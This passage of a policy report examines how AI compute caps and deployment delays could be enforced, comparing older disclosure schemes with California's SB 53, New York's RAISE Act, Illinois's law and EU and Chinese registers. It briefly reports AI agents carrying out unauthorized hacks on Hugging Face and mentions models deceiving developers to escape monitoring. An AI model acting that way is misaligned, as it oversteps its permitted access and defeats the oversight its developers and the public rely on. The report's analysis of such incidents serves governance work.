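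When students thought they had found an audit, they were right 31% of the time, because employers had similar-looking diversity statements and privacy notices across their websites. Even a candidate who found an audit would have struggled to use it, because none explained enough for a candidate to decide whether to apply. A fifth of the impact ratios were missing because auditors could leave out any group that made up less than 2% of the data. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the documents.

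The figures are also hard to compare. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, the city's rules let each auditor decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may exclude some historical data if they disclose the exclusion. If one audit reports a ratio of 0.85 and another reports 0.90, the difference may come from the auditors' choices rather than the tools.

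A job applicant can directly punish an employer only by applying elsewhere, which hurts an applicant who needs a job more than it hurts the employer. OSHA's press releases reached the employer's existing workers, who could put pressure on it together.

#### The state's audit and what followed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its own checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

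The city had relied mostly on complaints, and in those two years it received two. The auditors made test calls to the city's helpline and found that operators misdirected three-quarters of them. Even a perfect helpline would not have solved the problem, since rejected candidates rarely know that software ranked them. Cunningham and Witt (2026) argue more generally in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that often only a structured review will reveal a breach of such rules.

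The DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones, according to Langley (2026) in *NYC Local Law 144*, a reference page on a website about bias audits. Both groups had access to the public postings, so the results differed because of how carefully they looked and what they counted as a problem.

The department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has since become much more aggressive in general. Under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who became commissioner in 2026, it set up a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer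 Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on October 1 the department and two other city agencies declared that reliance on an algorithm does not excuse a violation. The mayor has also proposed a law that would let individuals and nonprofit groups sue over unlawful business practices.

None of this has yet produced a publicly known fine under Local Law 144. The department's record on other laws suggests that the law itself is part of the problem. In February 2026 the department wrote to more than 56,000 employers about sick leave, according to National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026). Virtually every employer in the city must offer such leave, so the department did not have to find out whom the law covered. It uses payroll records to calculate the share of employees who took leave and compares that share with a benchmark. A national survey had found that 46% to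 63% of people with paid sick leave used it. An employer whose staff almost never take leave should expect questions from the department. The benchmark is crude, because a firm with young and healthy staff could fall below it without breaking the law. The department says it will look for other evidence before charging anyone.

In September the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle the department's claims that it had underpaid workers. According to Mondaq's *Landmark DoorDash Settlement Confirms NYC DCWP’s Aggressive Enforcement Posture* (2026), the company must also send the department detailed monthly reports until at least September 2029, and its compliance monitor must certify compliance in annual sworn statements. Workers will be able to send details of their trips directly to the department, which can compare them with the company's reports. The comparison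 with Local Law 144 isn't perfect, since the sick-leave campaign and the settlement both came under new leadership. Still, in both the campaign and the settlement, officials knew who owed the duty and had a number to check.

### Would a compute-use report meet the same conditions?

Four conditions recur in these cases. A fixed deadline shows when a report is late, and a known list shows who owes one. Comparable figures let readers tell a good report from a bad one. Someone also has to penalize violators, whether by fining them or by refusing to buy from them. These conditions explain where each scheme was strong or weak, but the schemes are too few and differ in too many other ways to prove that the conditions cause success.

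| Scheme | Deadline | Known list | Comparable figure | Penalty in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Not needed, as inspectors find the breach | Not needed, as OSHA names the offender | Size of the fine | Fines and workers' reactions |
| Restaurant grades | Set by each inspection | All restaurants that the county inspects | Letter grade | Lost sales |
| Trial registers | Usually one year after the last main data | All registered trials | Results posted or missing | Warnings, but no known fine by the end of 2024 |
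| Local Law 144 | Yearly, if the employer uses a covered tool | None | Impact ratio, with gaps | No publicly known fine |
| Compute-use report | Every two weeks, if regulators adopt the proposal | Possible for developers, harder for chips | Share of GPU-hours, with disputed categories | None yet |

The deadline is the easiest condition for a compute-use report to meet. If developers had to publish every two weeks, as Larsen and Dean suggest, anyone could spot a missing report. A frequent deadline also makes it harder to publish only the flattering figures, as some New York employers seem to have done, because readers would ask why a developer that reported 14% in one fortnight reported nothing in the next.

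A list of developers would be short, since few companies can afford frontier training. But null compliance would recur if the law let each company decide whether it was covered, as Local Law 144 does. A rule that applied only to developers doing "significant capabilities research" would allow this. The law could instead cover every company with more than a stated number of chips, and require those that do no capabilities research to file a signed report saying so. Failing to file would then be a breach in itself, and a company that lied about doing no such research would have signed a false statement. The regulator would still need to find companies that had hidden their chips, which is much harder, as the last section showed.

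Two developers could classify the same experiment differently when reporting the share of their compute that goes to capabilities research. If auditors chose their own methods, as in New York, reported shares of 14% and 17% might result from the same conduct. The regulator would have to write one set of rules for classifying jobs and make auditors test it on identical examples. It should also expect many reports to land just below the limit, because an error of perhaps six percentage points would often let an auditor choose a figure that passes, much as a restaurant inspector can when a score is within a point of a better grade.

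It is less clear who would impose the penalty. Customers are unlikely to, because a developer that exceeds its research cap will probably offer them a better model sooner, whereas a dirty kitchen threatens the diner who learns about it. Investors may see a breach as a sign of ambition. Rivals have good reason to read the reports closely, just as law-abiding mill owners had reason to watch for lit windows, and they can complain to the regulator. But if the regulator does nothing, a rival may decide that it has to exceed the cap too in order to keep up, so publishing one breach could lead to another.

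Employees are a more promising source of pressure. Johnson's study suggests that employers fear their workers' reactions, and AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. The 1,100 or more who signed the July letter showed that many care about the pace of development. But many AI researchers own shares that may rise if their employer gets ahead, whereas factory workers benefit directly from safer machines. A few researchers might resign over a breach, but enforcing a cap should not depend on resignations.

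The effect Johnson measured would also be smaller in a smaller industry. One press release had as much effect as 210 inspections because many nearby employers read it and changed their conduct. Only a few companies could exceed a cap on frontier research, and a regulator could inspect all of them. Publicity would save the regulator little effort, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the penalty for the company that broke the rule.

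The regulator is therefore the most important reader, but it may act slowly. Outsiders could use the trial registers to name every late sponsor, yet the FDA took years to send its first formal notice. Legislators could reduce this risk by making some penalties automatic, as Congress did in the Acid Rain Program. For example, a developer could owe a fixed sum for each day its compute-use report is late, without an official having to decide. An automatic penalty is harder to justify when a reported share is slightly above the cap, because the excess may come from a dispute over classification. In such cases the regulator could first send a public warning with a date for correction, which is roughly what persuaded many trial sponsors to post their results.

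## What AI laws now require developers to register and publish

California, the European Union and China already make AI developers register, file or publish certain information, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. None of these laws caps compute or makes a developer wait before using a new model. They identify the developers and models that officials want to watch, and require those developers to describe risks and report serious accidents. A government could use the same offices, portals and penalties to enforce a compute or deployment limit, but only if the law also made developers disclose the facts that would reveal a breach.

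### From a proposed national register to state laws

In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, by Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. They wanted developers to tell the government about their largest models so that officials would know what existed before deciding how to regulate it.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly and required companies to say whether they planned to train such a model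 or acquire such a cluster in the next six months.

The proposed rule counted a cluster as very large if it could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. An H100's rated peak is about 10^15 operations a second, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s, as many as the developer in the earlier examples owns. A developer with two data centres of 60,000 H100s each, not joined by a fast network, would not have had to report either one as a cluster.

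President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The proposal is still the closest the United States has come to a recurring federal record of AI compute. It would have recorded planned training runs and machines, but not how developers divided their chip time.

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside safety audits, a way to shut models down and clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in 2025 he signed SB 53, a compromise based on transparency. Legislators in New York and Illinois then used SB 53 as a model.

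### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

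A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must review the framework every year. Whenever it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with the release date, intended uses and summaries of its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years.

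Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The public cannot obtain these documents through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, but amendments made them confidential and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

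These summaries are the only part of SB 53 that regularly covers internal deployment, but they describe only its dangers. The Act does not require developers to report when employees or AI agents first used a model, how many of them used it or how much chip time they used.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report, but the Act sets no fine for failing to publish one. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which would not deter the developer in the earlier example from a breach worth $200 million.

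The penalties also do little to discourage lying. Suppose a developer breaks its own framework and the Attorney General always obtains the maximum penalty. If the developer admits the breach, it pays $1 million. If it publishes a false claim of compliance and the state finds out, it pays $2 million, because the false claim is a second violation. Lying is therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%.

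The duty to follow one's own framework could still be useful for pacing. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models is voluntary, but if the company wrote it into its framework, the Attorney General could seek a penalty if the company broke it. Anthropic could still drop the wait at any time if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Massachusetts mill owners could also choose their own hours, but they had to post them before work began. A developer that can announce a change a month late can much more easily claim that it had already changed the rule.

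SB 53 also requires a developer to tell its safety staff about their rights as whistleblowers, either by displaying a notice in every workplace or by writing to them each year. The law's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who knew a cluster was missing from a report would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

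SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports but, unlike the Factory Act of 1844, includes no right of entry. The office gets no power under SB 53 to enter a data centre, question staff or inspect a job log. The Attorney General can investigate under other laws, usually after something has gone wrong.

### New York's register and Illinois's audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers will also file internal-use summaries, quarterly under the state's current guidance, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

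The main addition is a register of companies. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it trains, releases or runs a frontier model in the state. The statement must include the company's identity and contact details, and information about its owners if it is privately or closely held, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The company must also file again at least every other year and pay towards the cost of supervision, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The register does not list the companies' data centres or chips.

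New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state may also act against a company that fails to register, but a spokesperson declined to say how, according to The Paypers (2026). WRFA reported in September that the new office in charge had just made its first full-time hire. A new centre at Binghamton University will give the office scientific help, evaluating advanced AI systems independently and helping to review developers' frameworks.

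Each developer must first decide whether the law covers it. National Law Review advises companies to record in a memorandum how they classified their models and what they assumed about compute. The memorandum would be internal, so a regulator that had never heard of the company would not know to ask for it.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in two stages. Large developers must have a disclosure statement on file from January 1, 2027, when the whistleblower rules also take effect. They must publish a framework and have an annual audit from January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the same dates. A model released in 2027 will therefore be in use for months before the law requires a compliance audit.

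Illinois bars a covered developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid the fee (DLA Piper, 2026). Failing to file is therefore a breach in itself, which it was not under New York City's law on hiring software. To enforce this, the state would still need to know that the developer had trained a model above the threshold.

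Illinois's audit requirement is the first of its kind in American law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor each year. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. However, the developer chooses the auditor, so even an auditor who owns no shares in the developer has an interest in being hired again. Polluting plants in Gujarat also chose their own auditors before the experiment there.

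### Registration in Europe and China

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52 of its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model without notice from its developer, and must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk.

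Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documents that state how much compute they used in training, and supply them to the Commission on request. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A reported 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore represent between 0.84 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^25. That tolerance is reasonable when regulators use the number only to decide which developers get closer attention, but a binding ceiling would need a narrower margin or a lower limit on reported compute.

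The EU's penalties are much larger than those of the American states. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. If the developer stood to gain $200 million from a breach, a $600 million fine would deter it once the chance of punishment exceeded one in three.

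A separate European database will cover AI systems for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing credit. Providers must enter their name, the system's purpose and the countries where it is available. Most entries will be public, but those for systems used in policing and migration will be in a restricted section. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act also requires providers to register systems that fall under a listed high-risk use but that they believe are exempt, so regulators can see who has claimed an exemption. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. The database classifies systems by use and does not record how much compute was used to train them.

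China registers algorithms as well as services. Since March 2022, online services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch. Rules that took effect in August 2023 apply the same duty to generative AI and also require a security assessment. In practice, a public chatbot needs the authorities' approval before launch. The Administration publishes the names of registered generative AI services, of which there were 302 by the end of 2024.

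Chinese services must also display their filing number, so a user can spot an app without one. Fines under the algorithm rules reach only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but officials can also suspend a service. The generative AI rules do not cover research that a company does not offer to the public, so this register would not reveal a hidden training run or early internal use.

The table compares the main duties.

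| Law and start date | Who is covered | What the public sees | What officials receive | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework and a report on each new model | Incidents within 15 days and internal-use summaries, usually quarterly | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | As in California | Framework and a report on each new model | Registration, incidents within 72 hours and quarterly internal-use summaries | $1 million, then $3 million |
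| Illinois SB 315, January 2027 and January 2028 | Large frontier developers for most duties | Framework and redacted audit from 2028 | Disclosure statement from 2027 and audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU notification, August 2025 | Models above 10^25 FLOP | List of models with systemic risk | Notice within two weeks and training compute on request | 3% of revenue or €15 million |
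| EU high-risk database, December 2027 at the earliest | AI systems for listed uses | Most entries | Restricted entries for policing and migration | 3% of revenue or €15 million |
| China's registers, from March 2022 | Public services that could influence opinion | Service name and filing number | Details of the algorithm and a security assessment | 100,000 yuan, or suspension |

### The first year of SB 53

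Publishing a framework was probably the easiest of SB 53's duties. The legislature noted in the Act that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of these frameworks is weak evidence that the law changed anything. The state keeps no central list of frameworks, and anyone looking for a missing one has to work out which companies the law covers.

The frameworks made at least one allegation possible. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had treated this programming model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant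 for models that could also work independently for long periods.

The Midas Project found the discrepancy by comparing public documents, which is how the Act's supporters would want disclosure to work. But OpenAI had written both the standard and the report, so it could answer the accusation by explaining what it had meant. No public penalty appears to have followed.

Incident reports are harder to assess because they are confidential. Developers and members of the public submit them to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which does not include a count of the filings. Cal OES must produce annual summaries beginning on January 1, 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports it has received. The summaries will be anonymous, so they will not expose any developer to the kind of publicity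 that followed a press release about a dangerous workplace.

SB 53 did not cover the year's best-known incident, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody could easily fall outside all four.

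California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, but does not mention SB 53. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he had singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

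Bonta's release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Derek Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If OpenAI did stonewall investigators, that shows why a reporting duty needs a power to demand the underlying records.

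A reasonable defence of SB 53 is that its main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven co-writers, calls it a critical first step. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues think AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong policies, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets officials learn before they decide. They also say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of the writers have since joined the institutions they wrote about, including Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal and is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who is now at the Office of Emergency Services.

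A law can gather useful evidence without being ready to enforce a limit. In the first year, officials received confidential reports, but the public could not tell how many, and the most serious known incident became public through other channels. Officials therefore had some evidence, but outsiders had very little with which to check the officials' work.

### What a limit would need

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The next table compares these duties, and those in European and Chinese law, with the records needed to enforce each kind of limit.

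| Limit | Record needed | Nearest existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on a training run | FLOP for every large run | Europe's compute figure for each covered model |
| Cap on the share for capabilities research | All chip time, divided by purpose | None |
| Delay before public release | Date the model was finished and date of release | California's report gives the release date |
| Delay before internal use | Date the model was finished and a log of its use | California's and New York's internal-use summaries |
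| Idle hours for data centres | Operating times at each site | None in these AI laws |

These laws use training compute to decide whether a model or developer is covered, and sometimes require developers to report that figure, but none requires recurring reports on how a developer uses all its compute. The closest proposal is verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), which no legislature has adopted.

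A compute figure for one training run leaves out most of a developer's work. The developer in the earlier example has 100,000 H100-equivalents, which supply about 874 million GPU-hours in 26 fortnights (about a year). A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours, or 8% of the total. Without pacing, the developer would spend about 559 million GPU-hours a year on capabilities research. An accurate report of one 10^26 FLOP run would leave about 490 million of those hours unreported.

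Internal-use summaries also arrive too late to enforce a short delay. Suppose a rule forbids internal use of a model for 60 days after it is finished, and a developer finishes one on January 5, 2027. If researchers start using it on January 10, the breach lasts until March 6. The state might receive the first-quarter summary at the end of March, after the ban has ended, and the summary would not have to include the date use began.

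Lawmakers could fix this with a register that lists each model's fingerprint and the dates when training ended, internal use began and the developer released the model. Preparing an entry would take almost no work. The dates would still come from the developer, but an employee or embedded evaluator would have a precise statement to contradict.

A share cap would require more work, because the law would have to define capabilities research, require each developer to report a total for all its chips worldwide, and say who could inspect the job log. The existing registers could be used to list the companies that must file this report. But the American registers would omit a company that used large amounts of compute to run other developers' models, or to train many models just below 10^26 FLOP.

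California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify who is covered. A test based on the number of chips a company owns or rents would be easier for outsiders to verify than one based on training FLOP, because sellers and cloud companies keep records of chips.

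### Proposals to require more

Signatories to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, but the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. An outsider could see that a company had hired an auditor without learning whether the auditor had found a breach. The audit's main readers would be the company's own directors, who may have approved the conduct being audited.

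California is considering much stronger duties. In September Newsom ordered safety recommendations, including on how to report a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. On November 18 a panel of four experts, including Hadfield, published its proposals, which the state announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards and could order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

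The panel would also shorten the deadline for incident reports to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI has asked that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

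Some of the proposals aim to make auditors less dependent on the clients who choose them. The state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning evaluations itself. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Newsom has already signed laws to create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations, so officials would at least have a list of auditors to choose from when assigning evaluations.

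The most important recommendation for enforcing a limit is that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Together with the power to cap self-improvement, this would give California a limit and something for developers to report on regularly. These are only recommendations, and legislators could not begin proposing bills until they returned on December 7. A federal statute could also displace the state's rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

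The figure's usefulness would depend on how the law defined automation. In the earlier example, capabilities research takes 21.5 million GPU-hours a fortnight without pacing. If AI agents start half of the experiments and the law counts only that half, the developer reports about 10.8 million. If a researcher approves each of the agents' experiments with a click, the developer might claim that people started them and report almost nothing, although the chips would be doing the same work. Counting all capabilities research would avoid that dispute but bring back the classification problems of a share cap.

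## What should be public and what only the regulator should see

American state laws already divide what AI developers disclose between the public and officials. A law that enforced a compute limit would have to do the same with GPU-hours, job logs and lists of sites. If a regulator could enforce the limit equally well from confidential records, publishing them would bring only disadvantages. Lifland comes close to this view of his own proposal. He would prefer compute allocations to be public, but considers only outside verification necessary.

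### What publicity could add

Some developers might slow down if they knew their rivals were doing the same. Larsen and Dean argue that verified disclosures would let competitors and the public trust a company that says it is pacing its development, and that this could start a "race to the top". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that the political prospects of an agreement between countries can depend on whether each side can tell that the others are complying.

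Suppose a developer expects to gain $10 billion if it and its rival both hold back, lose $20 billion if it holds back alone, and gain nothing if it races. If q is the chance it assigns to its rival holding back, then holding back is profitable on average when 10q > 20(1 − q), or q > 2/3. A report that raised q from 0.5 to 0.9 would change the developer's decision. But if racing ahead of a restrained rival were worth $15 billion, the developer would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, and only a penalty could stop it.

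For this purpose, a developer needs to know only whether the rival kept to the limit, and a regulator could tell the developer that without sharing the rival's full records. Publication matters more if the developer distrusts the regulator or if the rival answers to a foreign regulator.

Employees benefit more directly, because they can check a published figure against what they know. An engineer who knows that one research project used 30,000 of the company's 100,000 chips for the whole fortnight can tell that a reported share of 14% is false. If the report is confidential, only the few people who prepared it know what it claims.

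Public filings also let outsiders see when a regulator is passive. For example, outsiders could count overdue clinical trials and see how rarely the FDA acted. If all filings are secret, outsiders cannot tell a regulator that ignores breaches from one that has found none.

### Posted railway rates

American railroads in the 1880s often charged large customers less than their advertised rates by secretly refunding part of the price. These rebates could ruin the customers' smaller competitors. The *Interstate Commerce Act* of 1887 required interstate railroads to print their rates in large type, keep copies in every station and file them with a new regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. A railroad had to give ten days' public notice before raising a rate, but could cut one immediately if it posted the new rate. Charging anyone more or less than the posted rate was illegal.

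Even this law did not require railroads to publish everything they gave the regulator. Railroads had to send the Commission the contracts they made with each other, but did not have to post them. The Commission decided how widely to publish joint rates for journeys over several companies' lines.

H. F. Douseman, a Chicago grain shipper, later testified that rebates stopped for six months after the Act, then returned and were frequent by the end of the first year. In 1898 the managers of the bankrupt Baltimore and Ohio Railroad wrote that more than half of the traffic on some lines moved below the published rates. dwkcommentaries' *Federal Regulation of Railroads During U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt’s First Term (1901-1905)* (2014), a lawyer's blog post, gives an estimate that rebates took 10% of railroad revenue before Congress acted again.

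Posting rates failed because it did not show what customers actually paid. A customer could pay the posted rate and receive a refund later. A railroad could also charge the correct rate on the wrong weight. In East Boston, Standard Oil's tank cars usually weighed 35,000 to 50,000 pounds, but the railroad normally billed them at 24,000. Favoured customers had no reason to report any of this. Their competitors often feared retaliation from the railroad, or asked for rebates of their own.

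Congress passed the Elkins Act in 1903, after courts had stripped the Commission of much of its power and rebates had revived, according to the encyclopedia entry *Elkins Act 32 Stat. 847 (1903)*. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Elkins Act* explains that the railroads wanted the law too, because large customers could demand rebates by threatening to use another line. The Pennsylvania Railroad championed a ban on rebates. The Senate passed the act unanimously and the House passed it 250 to 6.

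The Elkins Act, formally U.S. Congress' *To further regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the States* (1903), made any departure from a railroad's filed rate an offence in itself, so prosecutors no longer needed to show that another customer had paid more for the same service. Massachusetts had made the same change to its working-hours law a year earlier. Under the Elkins Act, both the railroad and the customer could be fined $1,000 to $20,000. The Act abolished imprisonment for these offences, but it let courts compel witnesses to testify in exchange for immunity.

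The Commission's head, Martin Knapp, said that rebates had since become as rare as forgery, according to *A Heavy Fine*, a newspaper item of the time. Accounts that Wisconsin officials examined show that he was too optimistic. One railroad paid $47,000 in rebates in March 1903, the month after the Act took effect, and $101,000 in July. The officials began investigating on September 29, and its recorded rebates fell from $46,000 in September to $9,000 in October and $666 in November.

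One company's accounts cannot show how much of that fall the investigation caused, but the timing suggests that railroads feared an inspector with access to their books more than they feared posted rates. Railroads also moved some favours into "midnight tariffs", which were properly published rates that lasted just long enough for a customer who knew about them in advance to use them.

Filing and posting also had different legal effects. In a 1907 case about the Cisco Oil Mill, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a rate could be in force even if the railroad had not posted it in its stations, because posting was meant to help the public find out the rate. The US National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* says the original law was not very effective in practice, but counts railroads' annual reports to the Commission among its most successful provisions. For a compute cap, this history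 supports giving the regulator the job log and the power to question staff before deciding what to publish.

### When publicity helps companies coordinate

Companies that agree to keep prices high have to stop one another from secretly cutting them. Two railroads might each carry 100,000 tons at $10 a ton, with costs of $6 a ton. If one wins 30,000 tons from the other by secretly offering those customers a $1 rebate per ton, it earns an extra $90,000. If it has to publish the cut and offer it to all its customers, and the other railroad matches it immediately, no traffic moves and the first railroad loses $100,000, so compulsory publication would discourage the cut.

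Railroad managers understood this. Albert Fink, who organized traffic-sharing agreements among railroads, supported compulsory publication of rates and wanted the government to enforce the agreements, according to Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a history hostile to regulation. Congress required publication but banned the agreements. After the Elkins Act passed, a witness told senators that it would save the railroads more than $100 million a year. Some of that saving came from powerful customers such as Standard Oil, so not all of it is evidence of harm to the public.

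A later change in the law provides a weak test. In 1980 Congress allowed railroads to make confidential contracts, and in 1986 it required them to disclose some terms of their grain contracts, but not the rates. Rates in the Plains then began to rise, and agricultural economists suggested that disclosure had helped the railroads coordinate. But export demand and the railroads' costs were also changing. Disclosure also had no discernible effect on prices in a laboratory version of the market. Federal Railroad Administration (1992) found that the number of contracts fell while the volume of grain they covered stayed about the same.

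Publishing compute shares would raise a similar problem. If developers could see exactly how much compute their rivals devoted to customers, they could all hold back capacity and keep prices high. The public does not need that figure to check a cap on capabilities research, so a report could give the share used for that research and combine all other uses into one figure.

American antitrust law has long treated competitors' exchanges of detailed information differently from exchanges of general information. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers that had exchanged detailed reports of individual sales and stocks. Four years later it allowed flooring manufacturers to share average costs and past sales without identifying customers. A private agreement in which AI developers exchanged compute figures and promised to slow down would be more open to an antitrust claim than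 reporting required by Congress. A statute could protect the required reports without permitting companies to discuss prices, which would partly answer Aidan Gomez's objection to an antitrust waiver.

### Secrecy, security and racing

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for developers to object to publishing their total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes how outsiders already estimate the computing capacity of five leading developers from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures. OpenAI has also used such numbers to promote itself. Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* reports on a memo in which OpenAI boasted that it planned to have 30 gigawatts of computing by 2030, compared with seven or eight for Anthropic by the end of 2027.

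How a developer divides that compute is more sensitive. Rivals might infer from a sudden rise in the share going to research that the developer had started training a new model. The job log is even more sensitive because it would show which experiments the developer thought worth running. A law should therefore specify in advance which figures will be public. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that the government might owe compensation for revealing trade secrets it had promised to protect, but not for revealing those a company had submitted knowing that officials could publish them.

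The security objection is strongest against publishing lists of sites, which could help thieves, saboteurs or hostile governments choose a target. Some of this information is already public. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists chip counts at named data centres, including 6,144 of one Nvidia model at a site in Armenia. But an official list would be more complete and reliable, and might include sites that nobody had noticed. A share cap applies to the developer's whole fleet, so the public report doesn't need addresses, but the regulator needs them to look for missing chips.

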